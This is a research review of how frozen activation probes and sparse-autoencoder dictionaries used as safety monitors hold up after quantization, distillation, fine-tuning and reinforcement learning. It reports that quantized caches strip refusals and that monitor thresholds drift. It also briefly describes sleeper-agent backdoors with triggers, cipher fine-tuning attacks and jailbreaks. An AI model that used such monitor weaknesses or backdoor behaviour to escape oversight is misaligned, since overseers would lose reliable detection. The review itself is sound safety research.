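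W_k ← Qᵀ diag(g) W_k.

In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) train the rotation instead of drawing it at random. When they tried 100 random rotations on LLaMA-2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations, the best beat the worst by 13 percentage points of accuracy. They also merge their residual-stream rotation into the weights, along with a second rotation inside each attention head.

After either method, the residual stream holds Qᵀx instead of x. A frozen probe then computes w·(Qᵀx) = (Qw)·x, so it effectively reads the direction Qw, whose cosine with w is typically about 1/64. The problem would not show up in the model's answers or its perplexity. Developers can fix it by treating the probe like any other matrix that reads from the stream and replacing w with Qᵀw, which restores the old score up to rounding error and needs no data. If the pipeline standardises activations, they must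 first fold the stored means and standard deviations into w and b, because those statistics were computed in the old coordinates.

The AUC of an unrotated probe needn't be near 0.5. If Q acts like a random rotation, the probe reads a random direction, for which

d′ ≈ z · |δ| / √(tr Σ),

where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution and tr Σ is the total variance within a class. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, measured |δ|/√(tr Σ) at between 0.84 and 1.56 in six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using harmful requests and ordinary instructions. At 1.56, a draw of z = 1 gives an AUC of 0.87 and a draw of z = −1 gives 0.13. A single test on a rotated model could therefore look like moderate drift by luck.

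The angle-based probe of Bakker and Louizos should be unaffected by such a rotation, since rotating two vectors together preserves the angle between them. But this holds only if developers recompute the reference activations by running the reference prompts through the rotated model. In their main tests on updated models, Bakker and Louizos kept the reference activations from the original model.

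The table summarises how to adjust a probe's weights. The papers state where each method acts, and the adjustments follow by algebra. Duan's benchmark showed little loss for the first two entries in the top row, but it didn't include a rotation method.

| Where the probe reads | LLM.int8() | SmoothQuant | QuaRot and SpinQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Keep w | Keep w, unless the method scales the residual branch | Use Qᵀw |
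| Output of a normalisation layer | Keep w | Multiply each w_j by s_j | Use Qᵀ diag(g) w |
| Value vectors in an attention head | Keep w | Keep w by default | Apply that head's rotation to w |
| Input to the last feed-forward matrix | Keep w | Keep w by default | Rotate w if the probe reads after an added Hadamard step |

### When rounding stops acting like noise

The estimate for LLM.int8() assumed that rounding errors act like independent noise, which can fail at 4 bits. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the residual stream at a single block and compared the effect with that of random noise of the same size. Rounding did far more harm to the models' ability to copy and look up earlier text. It turns every value smaller than half a step into 0, so it deletes part of the signal, as in the 4-bit version of the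 toy example.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu use the crest factor, the largest value divided by the root mean square, as a warning sign. The crest factor ranged from 7 to 47 for unrotated layer inputs and from 3.5 to 3.9 after a full rotation. One input in Qwen3-4B has a width that QuaRot's code can't rotate as a whole. Rotating it in blocks left a crest factor of 7.0, and quantizing only this input raised perplexity from 7.35 to 10.3.

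Rotation also helps little with tokens that have massive activations, according to *DFRot* (2024). The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, 2,622, would still add about 41 to every coordinate after a Hadamard rotation, compared with a typical value of 0.2.

These experiments measured text prediction and task performance, not probe accuracy. But if quantization rounds small values to zero, a probe that puts most of its weight on coordinates with small values should lose the most accuracy.

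### Feature damage that perplexity misses

Duan's *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for damage inside quantized models. An SAE is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Duan rounded the model's weights, ran the original and rounded models on the same text, and applied the same SAE to both. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its values in the two models had a correlation above 0.9.

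| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: features that survived | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features that survived | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of its features fell below the threshold. Most of the affected features were degraded rather than lost. At 6 bits, none of Gemma's features had a correlation below 0.5.

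The perplexity figures for Gemma are somewhat suspect because the unquantized model already had a perplexity of 459. A second method, which gave the model more context, lowered this to 46, still far above the 7.9 that Sathyanarayanan and Xu report for Qwen3-4B on text from the same source. A small improvement on such a poor baseline means little. The feature correlations don't depend on the perplexity method, but they come from one simple rounding scheme.

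In Duan's own benchmark, 8-bit and 4-bit quantization barely affected probes. The SAE study is consistent with this at 8 bits, where nearly all features survived. The 4-bit results seem to conflict, but the two studies quantized weights differently. The benchmark used NF4, a format that spaces its levels to suit normally distributed weights and rounds them in small blocks. The SAE study used evenly spaced levels and one step size for each output of a weight matrix.

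Probes may also withstand rounding better than single features do. Most features with high peak values survived 6-bit rounding. In Gemma, 92% of the top quarter by peak value survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. A probe that separates two classes well reads a strong signal, often spread over many features whose errors partly cancel. A probe for a faint feature is less protected from these errors. If independent noise lowers the correlation between a probe's old and new scores to 0.9, an AUC of 0.92 falls to 0.88.

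### Refusal directions in quantized models

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, so it works like a difference-of-means probe. Varshney computed it in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before and after simulated rounding of the weights. The cosine similarity between the original and rounded models' directions was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 (an angle of about 15°) at 4 bits.

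Sampling error alone can lower such a cosine. Varshney therefore split the prompts in half and computed the direction separately on each half, within the same model. The expected cosine between the two results is approximately

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = n|δ|² / tr Σ,

for n prompts per class. With 89 prompts per class, the halves of the 4-bit model agreed to 0.980 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The cosine of 0.9647 is well below that, so the direction did rotate. At 8 bits, Varshney found no detectable movement. By the same reasoning, a cosine of 0.996 that Chhabra and Khalili (2025) reported for a compressed Llama-2-7B can't be interpreted without the number of prompts, which they didn't give.

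A 15° rotation hardly matters if activations spread evenly, but it can matter a good deal if they don't. Varshney didn't measure a frozen probe's AUC here, but the 4-bit activations' projections onto the original direction were about 7% smaller on average. That reduction alone could change which activations cross a fixed threshold.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares projections prompt by prompt in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In both models, 4-bit rounding moved the state at the start of the reply along the refusal direction, and a mirrored version of the rounding error moved it the other way. The movement therefore depends on the particular error and not only on its size, so a monitor's scores could shift systematically. But the movement was a poor guide to behaviour, because in Llama the projection moved about as much in a setting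 where the model's compliance didn't change as in one where it did.

### Quantized caches

Language models store the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which developers can quantize separately from the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) found that quantizing the cache can remove refusals while barely raising perplexity. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity rose by 3%. Refusals broke down at 6 bits in Qwen2.5-7B but only at 2 bits in Gemma-2-9B.

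Outliers explain part of the difference. In some models, the channels that matter for refusal have small values and share a rounding step with much larger ones. Giving each channel its own step at Mistral-7B's most sensitive layer restored 77% of the lost refusals. In other models, the refusal channels are themselves outliers, and finer steps help little. In one such model, the rounding error at the most sensitive layer projected 8.2 times more strongly onto the refusal direction than in a model of the first kind.

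Xu and colleagues measured refusals, not probe accuracy, and the two can diverge, as they did after fine-tuning. Errors from quantizing the cache can still reach a probe, because attention carries them into the residual stream of later tokens. If the serving software processes the whole prompt before it quantizes the cache, these errors affect a probe on the response but not one on the prompt.

### Adapters trained on a quantized base

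In Duan's benchmark, QLoRA did far more damage than NF4 quantization alone. Duan's explanation is that quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint and can move the activations. That explains why fine-tuning is riskier than quantization, but not why fine-tuning a quantized model should be riskier than fine-tuning an unquantized one.

The evidence for that second claim is weak, because QLoRA wasn't consistently worse than LoRA when Bakker and Louizos used the same kind of training data for both.

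A quantized base could still add to the risk in two ways. The final weights are W + E + BA, where W is the unquantized base, E is the rounding error and BA is the adapter. First, because training starts from W + E, the adapter may learn to compensate for E as well as to perform the new task, and this may move the activations in additional directions. Second, rounding noise lowers a probe's AUC more once an adapter has weakened the probe. Noise with a tenth of the within-class variance lowers an AUC of 0.983 to 0.978, but an AUC of 0.856 to 0.844. That extra loss is small compared with the damage adapters typically do on their own.

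## Probes and feature dictionaries carried over to released models

Judged by AUC, frozen probes have mostly done better on released models than on the small adapters in Duan's benchmark, even though released models usually go through much more training. In October 2026, Tsatsos moved probes for harmful requests from four base models to eight successors and found almost no loss. But a monitor also needs a threshold, and on many released models the old threshold no longer works.

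### Four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos started from four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has an instruction-tuned successor from its own developer and a distilled successor from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning at this stage, so the distilled models are a test of large-scale supervised fine-tuning.

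The labelled prompts came from XSTest, whose 200 unsafe prompts share their alarming words with its 250 safe ones. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a person?" with "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos averaged the activations over each prompt's last eight tokens, standardised them, and fitted a logistic regression. He gave every model the prompts without a chat template so that a base model and its successors received identical tokens.

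A random split would have put very similar prompts in both the training and test data, so Tsatsos merged XSTest's 18 prompt types into eight groups, each keeping safe prompts with the unsafe ones that share their vocabulary. He trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, repeating this until he had tested on every group. He chose the layer using only the seven training groups.

For a second test, he trained the probes on all of XSTest and applied them to OR-Bench, an independent benchmark. There they had to separate 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 benign ones that sound harmful.

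In the table, a "new probe" is one trained on the successor itself. The share kept is the frozen probe's d′ divided by the new probe's d′. θ is the angle by which the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one has rotated in the successor.

| Successor | θ | cos θ | Share kept | XSTest AUC, base → successor | XSTest AUC, new probe | Change in OR-Bench AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
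| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.878 → 0.875 | 0.881 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.878 → 0.872 | 0.899 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.908 → 0.897 | 0.930 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.908 → 0.925 | 0.948 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.899 → 0.903 | 0.923 | +0.011 |
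| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.899 → 0.926 | 0.951 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.931 → 0.942 | 0.958 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.931 → 0.938 | 0.948 | +0.011 |

The AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. A frozen probe can gain because the successors separate the two classes slightly better than the base models do, so a comparison with the base model can hide a loss. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, the frozen probe gained 0.053 on OR-Bench and reached 0.755, but a new probe reached 0.815.

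The averages also obscure larger drops on some topics. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer for the distilled Llama model, AUC fell by 0.019 on average, but by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy. Duan would count both of these drops as large, although test groups of 50 and 75 prompts give noisy estimates.

Tsatsos warns that his confidence intervals for XSTest are too narrow, because any two of the eight rounds share six of their seven training groups. Even with this narrowness, the interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes a loss of 0.045. The four base models come from only two families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and all the distilled models come from one recipe. The instruction-tuned models ran outside their normal chat format, so the experiment doesn't show how a probe would do on the formatted prompts they receive in use.

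### The angle says little about the loss

Distillation rotated the harm direction by 30° to 35°, and the XSTest AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010. The two smallest rotations, both from instruction tuning, came with AUC gains of 0.027 and 0.006. Rotation angle and AUC loss had no clear relation in these eight cases.

Tsatsos also asked whether distillation rotates the harm direction more than other directions. He built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Each of the 35 ways to divide eight prompt groups into two sets of four gave one label. The other three marked prompts that open with "How", prompts with a capitalized word after the first, and prompts of above-median length.

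The harm direction rotated about as much as the directions from the 35 divisions. It rotated slightly more than all of them in three of the four model families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth, by margins of only about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the harm direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to turn many directions by about 30°, whether or not they concern safety.

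If the classes formed round clouds, a frozen probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. On the distilled models, the probes kept between 6 and 16 percentage points more than cos θ. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions that the probe doesn't read. Rotation into directions along which the prompts barely vary would have a similar effect. The rule also assumes that the probe points from one class average to the other, which logistic regression doesn't guarantee. On the instruction-tuned models, the fraction was sometimes above cos θ and sometimes below. Tsatsos treats the whole pattern as exploratory.

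### How much the probes read beyond alarming words

If a harmfulness probe mostly detects alarming words, it may keep working after fine-tuning even if the model's representation of harm has changed, because the fine-tuned model still has to encode which words are in the prompt.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for malicious prompts rely mainly on wording. Their probes distinguished malicious prompts from ordinary instructions and questions with at least 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the datasets they were trained on. Naive Bayes classifiers, which only counted words and short phrases, mostly exceeded 95%. The probes failed on malicious prompts from other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 99.4% accurate on its own datasets but caught only 0.5% of the malicious prompts in another benchmark, HarmBench.

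Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from malicious prompts but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned prompts from two of the datasets, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the malicious prompts. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful.

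The choice of training data may explain much of this failure. Ordinary instructions differ from malicious prompts in style as well as in harmfulness, so a probe can separate them without learning anything about harm. XSTest makes this shortcut much harder to use. Tsatsos trained text-only classifiers on the same XSTest groups. The best one, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728, and prompt length alone gave 0.508. The probes scored 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models and at least 0.872 on the successors, so most of their advantage over the text-only classifiers survived the change of model.

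That advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, where the text classifier scored 0.640 and the base models' probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's margin was only 0.03, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes use information beyond the words themselves, but part of that information is whether a prompt appears harmful.

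On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos kept the default threshold of 0 and did not adjust it to reach a particular false-positive rate.

### Old thresholds on new releases

Shire and Kim tested thresholds more directly. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the original model, then applied both the probe and the threshold to a released successor. They ran 18 tests on 16 pairs of public models, averaging the activations over each prompt's tokens.

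The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests. In the worst case, from Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, it rose from 1% to 15%. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts both increased.

Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, by contrast, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been and recall fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Version 0.2 also changed how the model encodes token positions and removed a limit on how far back its attention could reach, so new training may not be the only cause.

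The false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two in eight of the nine tests in the study's first phase, most of which moved from a pretrained model to a chat model. It did so in only three of the nine tests in the second phase, most of which started from a model that already followed instructions. Later updates may affect the rate less, but the two phases also differed in their data and prompt format, and Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

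### Probes for other properties

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested probes for information that chat models refuse to give. They asked Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-6B for contentious figures, such as the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The pretrained models answered, and they trained a linear probe to predict those answers from the activations on a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the occupation, country or person.

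The probe was applied unchanged to the instruction-tuned (chat) version of each model. Jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, made the chat models answer too, so that the probe's predictions could be checked. For many questions about countries and occupations, the unchanged probe predicted these answers about as well as a probe trained on the chat model. It often did much worse on political figures and invented names.

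When a frozen probe fails on an instruction-tuned model, the result is hard to interpret, because tuning may have moved the activations or changed the answers. Where the frozen probe did poorly, a new probe often did poorly too, which suggests that the signal was weak rather than that the old probe had become outdated. Shrivastava and Holtzman also measured success by correlation, which, much like AUC, is unaffected by a constant shift or rescaling of the predictions.

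Probes can also carry over between models trained from the same base. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then act harmfully. They detected the trigger with a direction computed from a pair of contrasting prompts. Tsatsos recounts that such directions generalised well between sleeper agents that had different hidden goals but the same base model, and failed across base models. This was an early sign that sharing a base model matters more than the details of later training.

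In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues instead trained one probe on activations pooled from many fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In a cipher attack, a customer fine-tunes a model to understand a code and then sends harmful requests in that code. The probe was 97% to 99.5% accurate on versions trained with ciphers absent from its training data.

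The probe had already been trained on many fine-tuned versions of the model, so this doesn't test a frozen probe from the base model. A probe trained only on plain text did worse on unseen ciphers. The evaluation also included no harmless requests in cipher, so the probe could have scored well by detecting encoded text. Still, the result suggests that training a probe on several fine-tuned versions can prepare it for the next one.

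Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, describes a case where fine-tuning turned a command name from evidence that a script was malicious into evidence that it wasn't. He compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity model built on Llama 3.1, as classifiers of malicious PowerShell scripts. For each malicious script, he replaced the suspicious command name with a neutral vector and measured the effect on the model's verdict. For scripts containing the download command Invoke-WebRequest, this lowered Llama's confidence that the script was malicious by 1.60 on its decision scale, but raised Foundation-Sec's by 1.13.

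Because of this change, Foundation-Sec missed all four malicious scripts Fetterman tried when he replaced Invoke-WebRequest with its standard abbreviation, iwr, while Llama missed none. The internal evidence of malice was still present in Foundation-Sec, but feed-forward layers reversed its effect. A monitor that reads this evidence before the reversal could therefore classify such a script correctly even when the model does not.

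Fetterman also fitted a linear probe on Llama's activations to predict how much four attention heads contribute to the verdict. The predictions correlated at 0.80 to 0.87 with the true contributions in Llama, but at only 0.41 with how much Foundation-Sec depended on a similar group of heads. The two correlations measure different quantities, so the gap between them doesn't show how much fine-tuning alone degraded the probe. The reversal is based on only 19 pairs of scripts, but it shows how an average over all inputs could hide a change in one group.

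### Feature dictionaries

A probe reads one direction that someone has chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give a broader view of what fine-tuning does, because they break an activation down into many learned features. In the version that Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) use in *Feature Drift*, the two steps are

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first step computes a value for each of the 65,536 features and sets all but the largest 100 to zero. The second multiplies the directions of those 100 features by their values and adds them up to get x̂, an approximation of the original activation x. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Each row of W_enc acts like a linear probe trained without labels, so an SAE from a base model also works as a large set of frozen probes.

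Early tests of moving SAEs from base models to chat models gave mixed results. Tsatsos reports that Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the base Mistral-7B and replaced the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions of them. This preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. On the first-generation Gemma 2B, however, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

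Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found a similar contrast with more specialised training. An SAE from Mistral-7B still worked reasonably well on a version fine-tuned for mathematics, while one from Gemma 2B degraded badly on a version fine-tuned for Python code. The average cosine between the two models' activations was 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair. However, the fine-tuned Gemma model had also been instruction-tuned before the Python training, so the code data may not have caused the degradation. First-token activations stayed almost identical in both pairs, as one would expect if massive activations persisted there.

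Galichin and colleagues measured the share of variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct in six models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text raised this share by about 5%, while switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, possibly because their pretraining had already included many conversations.

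One possible explanation is that the two models' activations are very similar. To test this, Galichin and colleagues looked only at tokens where the cosine similarity between them was below 0.9, which made up 13% to 17% of all tokens. The base model's SAE still captured much of what was specific to the chat model. But of all the features active in either model on a given token, only 10% to 50% were active in both.

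They call this "feature drift", meaning that the features persist but become active on different inputs. For example, they looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that respond more to harmful requests than to harmless ones. Only five of the top 64 in the base model were also among the top 64 in the chat model. A direction built from the chat model's 64 features controlled refusal. Removing it lowered the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's features lowered it only to about 70%.

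In this comparison, the chat model received its chat template and the base model received a simpler format, so some of the features may have responded to the format rather than the training. If the account is right, though, the direction of a monitor's frozen probe could keep its meaning in the dictionary while the features the probe relies on respond to different prompts.

Other researchers have instead looked for new features with crosscoders, which are SAEs that learn one dictionary for both models at once and so show which features the models share and which belong to only one. As Galichin and colleagues recount, crosscoders have found features for tool use and apologies that are specific to instruction-tuned models. The two findings are compatible, because an SAE trained on the chat model still reconstructed that model's activations about 9% better than the base model's SAE did, so the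 chat model could have some new features.

### Refusal depends on how the model learned it

The training method can also affect how a model computes a safety behaviour. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each safety decision, and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

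All three methods rotated the refusal direction away from the base model's, and each produced a different direction. In all three models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-based training.

The parts of the network that produced refusal also differed between training methods. In Llama, the strongest effect came from an attention head in layer 30 after ordinary fine-tuning and from the feed-forward part of layer 31 after reasoning-based training. After ORPO, the effect was spread over many feed-forward parts. These differences aren't purely due to the method, because ORPO needed paired answers and so used a different training set.

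*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also reports that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations, or removing it from them, has only a limited effect. But a direction that no longer causes refusal may still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it may still work for monitoring. Neither paper measured the AUC of a frozen probe. Tsatsos's probes tolerated rotations of up to 35°.

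### Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning compared

Meta says it trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so comparing it with the pretrained model measures their combined effect. Isolating the effect of RLHF also requires a checkpoint from just before that stage. Some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage.

Shire and Kim used such checkpoints from OLMo-2-7B and from Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. The last training stage of both models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Before each stage, they fitted a new probe and set its threshold at a 1% false positive rate, so the table shows the effect of each stage separately.

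| Step | AUC | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, pretrained to supervised fine-tuning | 0.973 → 0.976 | 5.9 | 71% → 90% |
| OLMo-2, then DPO | 0.986 → 0.986 | 1.05 | 83% → 84% |
| OLMo-2, then reinforcement learning | 0.986 → 0.986 | 1.06 | 83% → 84% |
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 0.987 → 0.986 | 0.78 | 83% → 78% |
| Tülu 3, then reinforcement learning | 0.987 → 0.987 | 0.91 | 83% → 81% |

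Supervised fine-tuning disturbed the threshold far more than the later stages did. Part of the effect may come from the prompt format, because the pretrained model read raw text and the fine-tuned one read a chat template. Shire and Kim summarise two other recent studies with similar results. One applied frozen probes across the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B and found that most of the gap between these and newly trained probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning. The other found that updating a model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning moved the threshold less than updating a pretrained model.

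Training after pretraining can make a signal easier for newly fitted probes to read, which is consistent with the gains in Tsatsos's table. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) fitted probes at each training stage of OLMo-2-7B for information that the model has to keep track of within a prompt. Their accuracy rose from 79% to 95% with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes for true and false statements made fewer errors on the later checkpoints of OLMo-3 than on the pretrained model, however many labels the researchers used. Neither result shows that a probe fitted to an earlier checkpoint still reads the signal correctly.

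Reinforcement learning may have a small effect because it changes a model so little. In a pilot, Tsatsos tested one checkpoint per family that developers had trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. For the same prompt, the activations before and after training had an average cosine of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe survives change. A longer run, or one that rewards something close to the monitored property, might have a larger effect. These comparisons also don't test RLHF with a learned reward model as a separate stage.

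### Why the LoRA benchmark looks worse

Tsatsos's results contrast with those for Duan's privacy and harmfulness monitors, and with those of Bakker and Louizos, whose XSTest probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 after training on refusals. They are consistent with the results for Duan's refusal-compliance monitor, which also uses XSTest and had a median AUC change of −0.005, well within the range Tsatsos found.

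The amount of training can't explain these contrasts, because Bakker and Louizos trained on at most 512 examples, a tiny fraction of what DeepSeek used for distillation. The starting point is also unlikely to explain them. Duan began with instruction-tuned models and Tsatsos with pretrained ones, but the stage-by-stage evidence suggests that later updates should change a model less.

Layer choice has been tested most thoroughly, and it explains little. Duan used six fixed layers, while Tsatsos chose the best layer on the base model, but his results hardly changed when he used one fixed layer per family. When he tried a difference-of-means probe at every layer, the worst average loss was 0.030. Shire and Kim tested every second layer in the first phase of their study, and only two of 156 combinations of model, dataset and layer met Duan's criteria for a large drop or an unusable probe.

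**Token position** is a more promising explanation. Duan reads the last token of the chat template, Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, and Shire and Kim average over the whole prompt. Cao and colleagues compared positions within the same fine-tuned models and found that separation survived at the end of the request but often not at the end of the template. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar pattern for authorship probes in released models. Frozen probes on the text itself lost at most 0.15 of d′ on average at any depth between the pretrained and final models. If d′ starts at 2, that loss lowers the AUC from 0.92 to about 0.90. At the last position before the answer, even newly fitted probes did worse on the final model than on the pretrained one in four of six model families. Neither study tested privacy probes, so these findings can't account for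 Duan's worst results.

Standardisation is largely untested as an explanation. Tsatsos and Shire and Kim both kept the base model's means and standard deviations, and their probes still ranked prompts well. Keeping these statistics fixed therefore doesn't ruin a probe by itself, but these results don't show whether standardising helps. The two studies also differed by a factor of several hundred in how strongly they penalised large weights.

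The monitored property clearly matters in Duan's benchmark, where privacy probes lost the most. Results on released models show a similar contrast. Between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the AUC of Shire and Kim's harmfulness probe rose slightly, from 0.909 to 0.913, while the privacy probes in *NeuroFilter* lost accuracy at most layers. These results aren't directly comparable, because accuracy depends on the threshold and AUC doesn't. Still, most tests on released models use harmful requests, and their good results may not extend to narrower properties.

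The training data may also matter. Duan, like Bakker and Louizos, trained some or all of the adapters on refusals, which are close to what a harmfulness probe measures. DeepSeek's distillation used mostly reasoning data. In Shire and Kim's own fine-tuning runs, safety data changed the false-positive rate more than general instructions did, as they had predicted. But most released chat models have also had safety training, and probe AUCs on those models held up, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

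**Different pass criteria** would produce part of the disagreement even if the models were the same. Duan judges each probe separately and requires an AUC of at least 0.75 on the base model. Three of Tsatsos's four probes would have missed that cutoff on OR-Bench, and his averages over eight prompt groups hide drops that Duan would have counted. Judging monitors at a fixed threshold makes a much larger difference. All 18 of Shire and Kim's tests on released models were successes by AUC, but 11 were failures if a monitor fails when its false-positive rate doubles or halves.

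## Experiments that follow or constrain the representation during training

Comparing a model before and after an update shows how much a frozen probe's accuracy fell, but not when it fell or what in the training caused it. Some researchers have therefore tested probes repeatedly during training. Others have added a term to the training loss, either to lower a probe's score or to keep a property readable.

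### How quickly a probe can go stale

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto trained small transformers, with 8 layers and 256 numbers per token, on 120,000 artificial stories. Each story filled a template with a name, a place, an object and other details, and Dingeto fitted probes at layer 4 to recover those details. The accuracy of probes fitted at one point in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps in all three runs. An affine map fitted without labels restored their accuracy every time, so the information was still in the activations.

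Dingeto doesn't name the model used in this test. It was probably one of the story models, because the probes also failed completely when moved between runs, which would be expected if each run had started from scratch. A model that has only just learned a toy task may reorganise its activations much faster than a finished language model does under fine-tuning. Duan's LoRA adapters usually did far less damage. The experiment shows that a probe can fail completely while the information remains, but 1,500 steps isn't a useful estimate for larger models.

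*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports a smaller loss in a larger model, a version of Olmo-3-7B trained on code by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The accuracy of a frozen probe for information within the prompt fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. About half of the frozen probe's loss was therefore due to drift, and the rest occurred because the information became harder for a linear probe to read. By contrast, Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning barely affected harmfulness probes. Details that a model has to keep track of within a prompt may be more fragile than the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

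Some probes keep working through long stretches of pretraining. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. On later checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, the probes kept an AUC of about 0.72 to 0.77. The probes were small transformers that read many layers together, though. A linear probe averaged an AUC of only 0.58 on the checkpoint it was trained on, so the result is weak evidence about linear monitors.

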